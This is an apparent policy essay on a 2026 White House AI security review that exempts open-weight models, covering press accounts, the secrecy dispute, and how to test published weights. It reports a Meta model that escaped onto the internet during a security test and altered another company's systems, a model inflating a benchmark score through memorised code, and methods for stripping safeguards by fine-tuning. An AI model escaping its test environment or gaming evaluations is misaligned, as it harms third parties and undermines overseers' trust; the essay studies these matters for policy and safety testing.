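Reports of the exemption appeared within hours. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) described an exemption for open models made by US companies. Bloomberg's story, carried by The Straits Times, instead said the government would not test the open-weight models of Chinese rivals. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave the most detail about the framework's wording. POLITICO also reported the exemption, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The next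 day, *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), an article for the conservative news site the Daily Signal, added that officials might change their minds.

| Account | Models outside the review | Sources | Later inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal | Open models made by US companies | People familiar with the matter | Possible after a jump in capability, according to a Xinhua summary |
| The Straits Times, carrying Bloomberg | Open-weight models from Chinese companies | People familiar with the matter | Not mentioned |
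| Axios | Open models generally | Multiple people briefed on the meetings | Not mentioned |
| Dahlkamp and colleagues, POLITICO | Open-source and open-weight models generally | Three people familiar with the policy | Not mentioned |
| Mitchell, Daily Signal | Open-weight models, for the time being | People familiar with the meeting | Under consideration |

The Journal's and Bloomberg's accounts are probably both right, although they look contradictory. Axios' sources said that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. That definition excludes every open-weight model, wherever its developer is based. Each outlet seems to have stressed the part of the exemption that it thought would most interest its readers.

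Besides the Daily Signal, the Chinese state news agency raised the possibility of later inclusion. Drawing on the Journal's reporting, 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) said that open-weight models exempt at first might have to undergo review after a breakthrough in their capabilities.

All five accounts rely on unnamed sources. Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity because the discussions were private, and White House spokespeople had no immediate comment, according to NDTV Profit's copy of the story, *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*. The exemption is still well supported, because several newsrooms reported it separately and an unnamed White House official later told *WIRED* much the same. The framework's exact wording is less certain, because outsiders cannot check it and some of the people describing it may have worked for companies with an interest in how the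 public understood it.

According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they have been released. This clause does not explicitly protect a model that a company has finished but not yet published, although the definition of a covered model would exclude that model too. The clause also would not stop the government from using another law against a published model.

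The framework has stricter conditions for the closed models it covers. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from various parts of the administration would review the models together, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to finished as possible. Employees' access would also be limited. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's own staff, who often use a new model at work long before customers can.

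The White House did not explain the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested two likely reasons. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so a government safety review of it might achieve little. Officials may also have wanted more American companies to publish weights, to compete with cheap Chinese models. Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had recently said in an interview that the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source".

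The first reason is weak for this review because the benchmark measures a model's skill at cyber operations, which the model keeps when a user removes its safeguards. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) similarly pointed out that making the weights downloadable does not remove the risk, and predicted that the exemption would become harder to defend as open models approached the cyber capabilities of closed ones.

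The second reason fits the public record better, including the Action Plan and Cairncross's remarks. A simpler possible explanation is that officials considered open-weight models too weak to worry about. POLITICO described them as not yet matching the top American models. But then the exemption would hardly be necessary, because the review already excludes models below the classified threshold. The exemption matters only for open-weight models that are good enough at hacking to cross the threshold, and those are the models with the strongest case for review before release.

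### What the framework left unclear

People briefed on the framework told Axios that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Companies and the White House could therefore disagree about whether a model was covered. Ramkumar's sources expected the review to cover the most powerful tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part.

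This is hard to reconcile with the order, under which the NSA's director applies a threshold on a classified test. The threshold may be precise but unknown to the people who spoke to reporters. If so, a company could get an answer by asking the government about its model, as paragraph (b) allows. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Mitchell that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

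A White House official declined to disclose which metrics the testers would use or how they would report the results, according to Herald Business' *White House finalizes AI security testing framework*. Campus Technology reported that officials were still settling the roles of NIST and CISA. Outsiders did not know which organisations would be trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that even US allies outside the process would have to guess how the administration planned to carry out the policy.

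Nolan found that companies that publish weights were also unsure whether the government would accept their models if they volunteered them for review, or what submitting one would mean in practice. The order lets "AI developers" ask for an assessment. But if the framework defines a covered model as a closed one, the NSA's director could presumably not designate an open-weight model, however well it did on the test, and the provisions on early access would not apply to it. A developer with a CAISI testing agreement could still submit an open-weight model under that agreement, but doing so would not bring it into the federal review.

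Some companies might want a place in the review. Nolan reported that some smaller and open-source developers feared customers would come to prefer closed models because those were "government-approved". The review doesn't certify that a model is safe, but a bank choosing between two suppliers may not care much about the difference between review and certification.

The reported definition also leaves a gap for models that change status. A developer can offer a model as a hosted service first and publish its weights a month later, a sequence that Meta's safety framework provides for. The model is closed when it first launches, so the government could review it like any other closed model if only its present status counts. If the developer's plans count, a company could avoid the review by announcing that it would eventually publish the weights. None of the reports on the federal framework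 settles whether plans count.

### The dispute over secrecy

Nobody in this dispute strongly objected to keeping the test questions secret. A developer that knew the tasks in a cyber benchmark could train its model to do badly on them, and an adversary that knew them could learn which attacks the NSA worries about most. Mitchell reported that Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works.

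Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the framework was still changing, according to Mitchell. A Semafor column made a better case. It argued that private companies know more about AI safety than the government does, so the real use of the review is to show officials early what is coming. That knowledge could help the United States carry out cyberattacks and defend against them, and a government would want to keep it private anyway.

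This is a reasonable argument for keeping the results secret, but a much weaker one for hiding the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or how to apply. Most of these facts reached the press within a day, with no obvious harm to security, but there was no official text to check them against.

The decision drew criticism from both parties and from people outside them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling", Forlini reported. Representative Lori Trahan told Mitchell that it was disappointing. According to Nolan, she argued that oversight of AI belonged in a civilian agency, where people could question it, not inside the national security apparatus. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reported that, on the day of the briefing, Senate Democrats criticised the administration's handling of AI as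 "unpredictable".

Sam Hammond, AI policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation, requested a copy of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records. Hammond argued that final decisions of this kind are "textbook public records" and that the agencies could not claim executive privilege, which protects some of the president's confidential communications. The act does not require agencies to release properly classified information, so even if the request succeeded, the released copy would probably omit the benchmark and its threshold. It could still confirm the wording of the exemption.

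Twenty-eight organisations from the left and right wrote to President Trump on September 9, asking him to publish the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) accepted the aim of advancing AI safely and asked for an open process. The signatories wrote that the government has a "fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of its reviews (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

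The coalition also objected on competition grounds. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), an article on the letter, sets out the coalition's argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies while everyone else works without seeing the rules. Officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A company that has read the rules can plan a launch around them and knows whom to call. Developers whose models are exempt are also at a disadvantage, because they cannot read the exemption they rely on and may be among the last to hear if officials narrow it.

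### Whether the review is voluntary in practice

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" (quoted in Nolan). The law does not support that description, since the order creates no penalty for refusing and disclaims any authority to require a licence, but the experience of closed developers in the summer of 2026 gives it more support.

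In April, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding security flaws, and strictly limited its release. In June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of the company's later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls legally limit giving goods or technology to people in other countries or to foreign nationals inside the United States. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) explained that these controls barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use the two models. Anthropic revoked access to both. According to Forlini, the government then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they became available again.

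On June 22, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws. Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. The government let OpenAI's model go ahead but put export controls on Mythos 5, and Axios could find no explanation for the difference. One benchmark doesn't measure everything that might worry an intelligence agency, but the two companies could hardly have predicted the different treatment from any published rule.

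Three days later, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had now asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the day before. Altman told employees in a memo that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI agreed to the request and launched GPT-5.6 on July 9, after working closely with officials. Google announced on July 21 that it too had given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

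These events do not show that the federal review is compulsory. They all happened before officials had finished the framework, and the one clear act of compulsion relied on export law. None of the companies refused a review and released its model anyway, so nobody knows what would happen to one that did.

They do show that the government could stop a closed model and was willing to use that power at short notice. A company deciding whether to volunteer would take this into account. Industry executives told the Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged after the release. For the few companies with the strongest cyber models, the review is probably best understood as legally optional but expected in practice. Companies with weaker models face much less pressure.

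In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the end of a policy of doing nothing but objected to "ad hoc opaque politicized decisions" about who could use the best models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a more systematic arrangement, partly in response to similar complaints from industry. Bloomberg reported that it would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms largely supervise themselves.

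Anthropic could comply with the Commerce Department because it controlled access to its models. A company that has published its model's weights no longer has that control, so officials have real power over an open-weight release only before it happens. The exemption removes the one routine occasion for them to examine the model before release.

Open-weight developers are still subject to the law despite the exemption. In 2024, NTIA staff mentioned the Export Administration Act as a possible basis for restricting weights, though they did not examine the question in detail. A developer that publishes a highly capable open-weight model in 2027 would have no obligations under the federal review. But it also could not point to a completed review if another part of the government objected at the last minute, whereas OpenAI and Google can at least say that officials saw their models beforehand.

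### From August to December 2026

Signs that the exemption might be temporary came quickly. On August 13, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised a new *WIRED* report in *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026). A White House official had told *WIRED* that the framework would probably cover open models within the next few months. These models would face testing before release once they reached the "frontier" capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

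This condition uses a fixed threshold, the level of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, whereas the August framework's "state-of-the-art" threshold rises each time a leading company releases a better model. An open-weight model that is always a few months behind might never qualify as state-of-the-art, but open-weight developers will reach the level of GPT-5.6 if they keep improving, even if closed models remain well ahead.

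According to the same summary, officials also worried that if only closed models could get official recognition, businesses might hesitate to use open models, even cheaper ones, and American companies would have less reason to make them. According to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back*, this gap in recognition had started to matter to banks, payment firms and merchants choosing AI suppliers. But the officials recognised that including open models in the review also had a commercial drawback, because a compulsory test of up to 30 days could hold back development.

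Other parts of the government found the framework too vague, so they were pressing the White House for a fuller arrangement with the leading companies. The official told *WIRED* that the framework remained voluntary largely because Trump insisted that formal regulation would only help China overtake the United States.

As far as public reporting shows, the extension had not followed by early December. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had not yet released the framework's text, and later news coverage gives no sign that this changed. When officials met the signatories of the September accord on December 3, the White House statement reported by CNA dealt with audits and internal controls.

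By then, the administration's tone on open-weight models had warmed. On November 23, Nvidia's board announced that it would reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive after a personal scandal. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Trump and Vice-President J.D. Vance had intervened in the decision, partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open-weight models. On November 24, a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support for" such models.

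The Reuters story, carried by The Straits Times, mentioned the summer's exemption and reported no change to it. The official's statement confirms the administration's general support for open weights, but the official did not say whether an open-weight model at the level of GPT-5.6 would have to undergo testing. That support is compatible with either answer, as was the Commerce Department's 2024 advice. Because the exemption is in the framework and not in the order, officials could end it without a new order from the president and without telling anyone except the companies they chose to brief.

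## Testing a model that its users can change

Two days after the White House briefed companies on the exemption, Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, defended it in the Washington Examiner article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). A government tester can examine a closed model as a single product, but users may turn a published model into thousands of variants by fine-tuning it, compressing it and attaching tools. Oktenli argued that a federal test of the original could become obsolete within days and still give users a "misleading government-approved glow".

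### How a test result goes out of date

Oktenli is right that a reassuring test result may no longer apply after users change the model. Someone who downloads a variant may not realise that the government tested a different version, and the two can differ even if nobody meant any harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, cites evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used data can weaken a model's refusals.

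An alarming test result stays valid much longer. If testers find that a model can break into company networks, that remains true however many variants users make, because anyone can still get the original. The federal review is meant to identify models above a threshold of cyber capability, so users' changes are least likely to overturn the results it most needs.

The risk of false assurance depends on what the government tells the public. One of Oktenli's own proposals, that developers publish a hash of each model, would reduce that risk. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. Users could then check whether their copy is the version the testers examined.

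Oktenli would also move government testing towards complete systems in use, with their tools, permissions and network access. A bank that plans to give an agent access to its payment system would learn more from such a test than from a score for the model alone. But an attacker would not submit a system for testing, so this proposal does little about deliberate misuse.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, replied to the general argument a week later in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He pointed out that people can also fine-tune away the safeguards of some closed models, and that nobody treats this as a reason to leave safeguards out. The comparison only partly holds, because the provider of a closed model can suspend a customer who does this. MacCarthy's example of Meta is stronger. During a security test, Meta's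 closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no sense in testing it less rigorously because of that.

Neither point accounts for the changes users will make to the model. To account for them, testers have to make such changes themselves before release and measure the strongest version a capable user could produce.

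### Three tests of the same weights

In an as-shipped test, evaluators use the model exactly as the developer publishes it, including its trained refusals. If it declines to answer, they can't tell whether it was able to. In a test with safeguards removed, they use a version that no longer refuses, so the score reflects what the model can already do. In a test after adverse fine-tuning, they first train the model further in the dangerous subject and give it suitable tools, as a determined attacker might.

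| Test | Whose use it represents | What a low score means |
|---|---|---|
| As shipped | Someone who runs the original model and tries various prompts | The model is hard to misuse through prompts alone |
| Safeguards removed | Someone who downloads a copy that another person has altered | The model lacks the ability, whether or not it would refuse |
| After adverse fine-tuning | A skilled team with money, data and computers | The extra training that testers tried did not make the model dangerous |

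Z.ai and Concordia AI sort possible users into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. These groups overlap in practice, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for others to use. Test scores for the model as released may therefore not describe the version that even an unskilled attacker will use. Their framework recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could get it to do. Z.ai publishes the weights of its own models, so this harder test would apply to its own products.

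Specialists broadly agree that open-weight models should be tested after malicious fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes it part of any worst-case assessment, but adds that nobody has settled how to estimate the worst case rigorously. The result depends on the training data, the length of the training and many technical settings, and testers can't try every combination. Casper and colleagues note that measures that hold up against one kind of alteration can fail against another, and that no existing set of tests covers every kind. A more skilled team might therefore get more out of a model than the testers did.

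Few developers have reported testing a deliberately altered version of their model. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models, each released by a different organisation between January and October 2025. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss included results from such a test. The other nine developers may have run tests without reporting them, but outsiders have no results to check.

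### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, and could train a finished model further but not build a comparable one from scratch.

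The team made one version of the model that refused almost nothing. It then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, using the internal system with which OpenAI trains its own reasoning models. The biology version was trained on specialist questions and learned to use a web browser better. The cyber version was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player must break into software to find a hidden string of text.

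For comparison, the team used o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High level of danger in both subjects. In biology, it also tested three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Where possible, it compared the models' scores with human experts' scores.

The biology results show that testing a model only as released can be misleading. On one set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the additional training, it scored above the approximate expert level of 20%. On another test, which asks for the mistakes in laboratory instructions, the altered model scored below the experts even though it had been trained on similar material. Across the four internal biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three.

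The altered model was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but usually by a small margin. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the team did not give the Chinese models the same malicious training.

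In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the change was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss scored above o3. In five simulated networks, where a model has to link several steps into one attack, no model succeeded without hints from the team. Removing refusals could not help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early, and training on hacking exercises did not fix those general weaknesses.

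OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company used the study to find out whether an attacker could bring the model up to the High level, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either subject. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored close to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that their results, alongside other evidence, contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

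OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the method while there was still time to change it. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that OpenAI had fully met five of METR's six most urgent requests, all except the one for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI answered that it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see how the altered model scored but not what score would have stopped the release. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published review, and METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request.

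The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's training data. METR adds that the study's assumptions leave out a biology company with more resources than the imagined attacker. Such a company might retrain the model for legitimate research and publish the result, which other people could then build on. OpenAI had not asked METR to consider this case.

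The conclusion about gpt-oss also can't be applied to newer models. In 2025 the team could point out that the altered model was weaker than o3, which was itself below the High level. A developer whose open-weight model matches the closed models of 2026 could not make that argument.

### Published tests from 2026

CAISI regularly tests open-weight models and publishes the results. Its reports cover cyber skills in most detail. (CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.)

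| Open-weight model | Date of report | Result | Closed models on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | December 2025 | 40.0% on Cybench | GPT-5: 73.5% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 8, 2026 | 21.4% on ExploitBench | Opus 4.8: 38.1%; GPT-5.5: 40.7%; Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 23, 2026 | Step 17 of a 32-step network attack, on average | Best US models: step 28.5, on average |

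When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, it also ran gpt-oss, an older model. gpt-oss scored higher on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, with 49.5%, but Kimi K2 Thinking won on CVE-Bench, another cyber test, by 50.5% to 42.2%. Whether Kimi K2 Thinking advanced the hacking skills of open models therefore depends on which test is used. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading US models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

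Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench tests how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June, with cyber skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

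CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 at 24%. CAISI's report two weeks earlier had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, so a gap of two or three points between reports means little. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. But in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the network had no one defending it and the testers gave the model its initial access.

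All of these tests ran the open-weight models essentially as shipped. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, adding no filters and leaving the trained refusals in place. CAISI says that it did not test a version with those refusals removed and that its misuse results are therefore a lower bound.

This limitation matters less for cyberattacks than for biology. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack but stated no criminal purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either. Both models seldom refuse such tasks, so testing them as shipped should give nearly the same score as testing them with safeguards removed. GLM-5.2 did decline some sensitive biological questions, though fewer than the US models did, so its as-shipped biology score could understate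 the knowledge an altered copy would reveal.

The charity SaferAI got a starker result from the same model, GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Refusal rates depend heavily on how testers word their requests, which is another reason not to judge published weights by them. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reported in August that researchers at the university and the non-profit FAR.AI had tested 21 popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one.

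In October, the security company Irregular published a test of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular used the official release in 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open-weight models in cybersecurity.

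Irregular also found a problem with a separate test, in which the model had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. In about 80% of the successful runs examined, the model benefited from remembering code from its training. It could sometimes spot the planted flaw by recalling the original code, so the score overstated its skill at finding unknown flaws. Switching off the internet doesn't prevent this. Secret tests such as the NSA's benchmark reduce the problem if their tasks are new, which is a point in favour of government testing.

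The evidence so far suggests that Oktenli's argument is weakest on hacking, the one subject the federal review measures. Open-weight models rarely refuse realistic hacking tasks, and extra training in hacking barely improved gpt-oss. But the gpt-oss result comes from one older model, and training on a larger scale can work. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai deliberately improved GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks. Better tools could also help an attacker, particularly if the model fails because it plans poorly.

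### Marginal risk and its main difficulty

A high score does not show that publishing a model would do harm, because attackers may already have something as good. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore suggests measuring marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with closed models, older technologies or another suitable reference point. For example, a model that explains how a dangerous virus spreads adds little risk if an encyclopedia gives the same explanation. NTIA staff also used marginal risk as their standard.

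Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating how much risk open models add. An analyst describes the threat and who would carry it out, estimates how serious it already is without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily society could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list, they found six incomplete.

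Their own trial analyses found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models had made such images much easier to produce and there were already real victims. The cyber analysis dates from February 2024, when they knew of no evidence that criminals had automated such searches with open models, and it needs redoing for models that can attack a whole network.

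The main objection is that if each new model only has to be about as dangerous as the last, small increases in risk can add up over many releases to a level that nobody would have accepted at the start. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk against it. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

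A fixed limit becomes less useful once someone has published a model above it, because holding back the next model of similar strength doesn't protect anyone from the copies already in circulation. The limit does the most good when it is applied to the first open-weight model that would cross it, and finding that model requires testing the leading candidates before release.

### An invented example

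The numbers and limits in this example are invented. A developer wants to publish a new model, and testers ask it 100 questions whose correct answers would help an attacker. The model gives dangerous help on 4 of them as shipped and on 70 with its safeguards removed. The best model already available for anyone to download gives it on 66, also with its safeguards removed. Three possible rules lead to three verdicts.

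| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| As shipped, the model may help on at most 10 questions | 4 is below 10 | The model is safe, so publish it |
| With safeguards removed, it may help on at most 50 | 70 is above 50 | The model is dangerous, so keep the weights private |
| With safeguards removed, it may help on at most 5 more than the best published model | 70 − 66 = 4, which is below 5 | The model is dangerous but adds little, so publish it |

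The as-shipped rule suits closed models better, because it gives the developer of an open-weight model credit for refusals that users can remove. The fixed limit of 50 accounts for the danger, but an attacker who can't get the new model could use the one that scores 66.

The marginal rule takes that alternative into account, but it also allows the drift that its critics fear. If this model and four successors each beat the previous best score by four points, the best score rises from 66 to 70, 74, 78, 82 and 86. Every release passes, although the last model scores 20 points above the starting point. The developer could prevent this by always comparing new models with today's best score of 66, or by adding a fixed limit that no release may exceed.

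The four-point difference may also be due to chance. If each model had answered its own random sample of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.66 × 0.34/100), or about 6.6 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, or 13 points, so the new model could be clearly more dangerous than the old one or slightly less dangerous. Reducing the margin to four points would take about 1,000 questions per model. Giving both models the same questions would usually narrow the margin too, because neither would get an easier set.

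The questions also don't all matter equally. If the four additional answers cover the one step at which would-be attackers usually fail, they could matter more than the other 66. None of the three rules uses a score after adverse fine-tuning, which might be well above 70.

### What a 30-day government test could establish

Thirty days is enough time for useful work. When METR and others reviewed the gpt-oss study, OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and it still added training data and reran an evaluation. The British and American institutes published their preliminary findings on Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot launched it as a hosted service and four days before the company's own deadline for publishing the weights. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to run its own safety tests.

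In a month, a prepared government team could establish whether a model it received exceeded the cyber threshold. It could also measure how much capability went unseen in testing because the model refused requests, and make a first attempt at adverse fine-tuning. It could estimate the marginal risk by running the best published model through the same tests. The team would need the weights to alter the model, or a developer willing to do the training for it. It would also need suitable computers and training data ready before the first day.

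Testing almost finished models, as the officials prefer, would suit open-weight releases well because the results would apply to nearly the same file that the public will download. If the developer makes a substantial change after the test, the team should repeat the affected parts. Z.ai and Concordia AI recommend the same after any material change to the training, the tools or the form of release. Publishing the weights of a model that had passed as a hosted service would count as such a change.

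The team could not establish the model's maximum capability, because attackers have years to work on published weights and will have tools and training methods that don't exist during the test. Officials could conclude only that the testers had failed to bring the model above the threshold with a stated amount of training and a stated set of tools. They should date this finding and review it when methods improve.

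A test of the model's own hacking skills would not cover biological weapons, the subject in which removing the refusals made the greatest difference to gpt-oss. It would also miss a risk described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Officials would also have to weigh the benefits of publication separately, as Kapoor and colleagues say of any estimate of marginal risk.

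A result above the threshold would be the most useful, because the developer could still delay the release, offer the model only as a hosted service, or give defenders access first.

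## Safeguards and correction once weights are public

A developer can still change its plans after testing an open-weight model, but it loses most of its options once it uploads the weights. After that, each copy has only the safeguards built into the weights, and a correction reaches only the users who install it.

### What publication makes permanent

Account bans, service filters, usage logs and forced updates do not work on copies that people run themselves. The developer also cannot recall the weights, because it has no list of who downloaded them, and any of those people can upload the file elsewhere.

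The copies also change as they pass from one company to another, often in different countries. Casper and colleagues point out that such supply chains make it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm, and that any participant can slip harmful behaviour into the model. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

Once a model's weights are public, a corrected version fixes a fault only for users who choose to install it. A hospital whose model misreads drug doses has good reason to install the repaired version, although it may have to repeat its own fine-tuning and testing first. Someone who uses the same model to write malware will ignore a new version that refuses to do so.

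This makes the decision to publish more consequential. The developer of a closed model can start with moderate safeguards and tighten them at the first sign of abuse. Before releasing an open-weight model, the developer must build in any protection against deliberate misuse that it wants every copy to have.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

The most common safeguard of this kind is a trained refusal, which developers add after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of general text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that pretraining gives a model its abilities more or less indiscriminately and that later training mainly brings them out in usable form. On this view, a model that refuses to answer still has the knowledge, and a little more training can remove the refusal without teaching the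 model anything new.

Researchers have tried to build more durable safeguards. Unlearning methods train a finished model to lose its knowledge of a chosen subject. In tamper-resistant training, the developer typically simulates attacks on the model and adjusts the weights so that similar attacks make slow progress.

The inventors of these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best of them last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

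*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI test of 21 models, which included five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The team tried nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most effective settings for each model. It counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general ability, since a model that complies with every request but has lost its knowledge is not much use to an attacker. Every model, hardened or not, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

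Other defences work during fine-tuning, for example by adding safety examples to the customer's data, while some repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues note that most of these require a provider who controls the fine-tuning. They can protect a closed model that customers adapt on the developer's servers, but nobody can make a person with a private copy use them.

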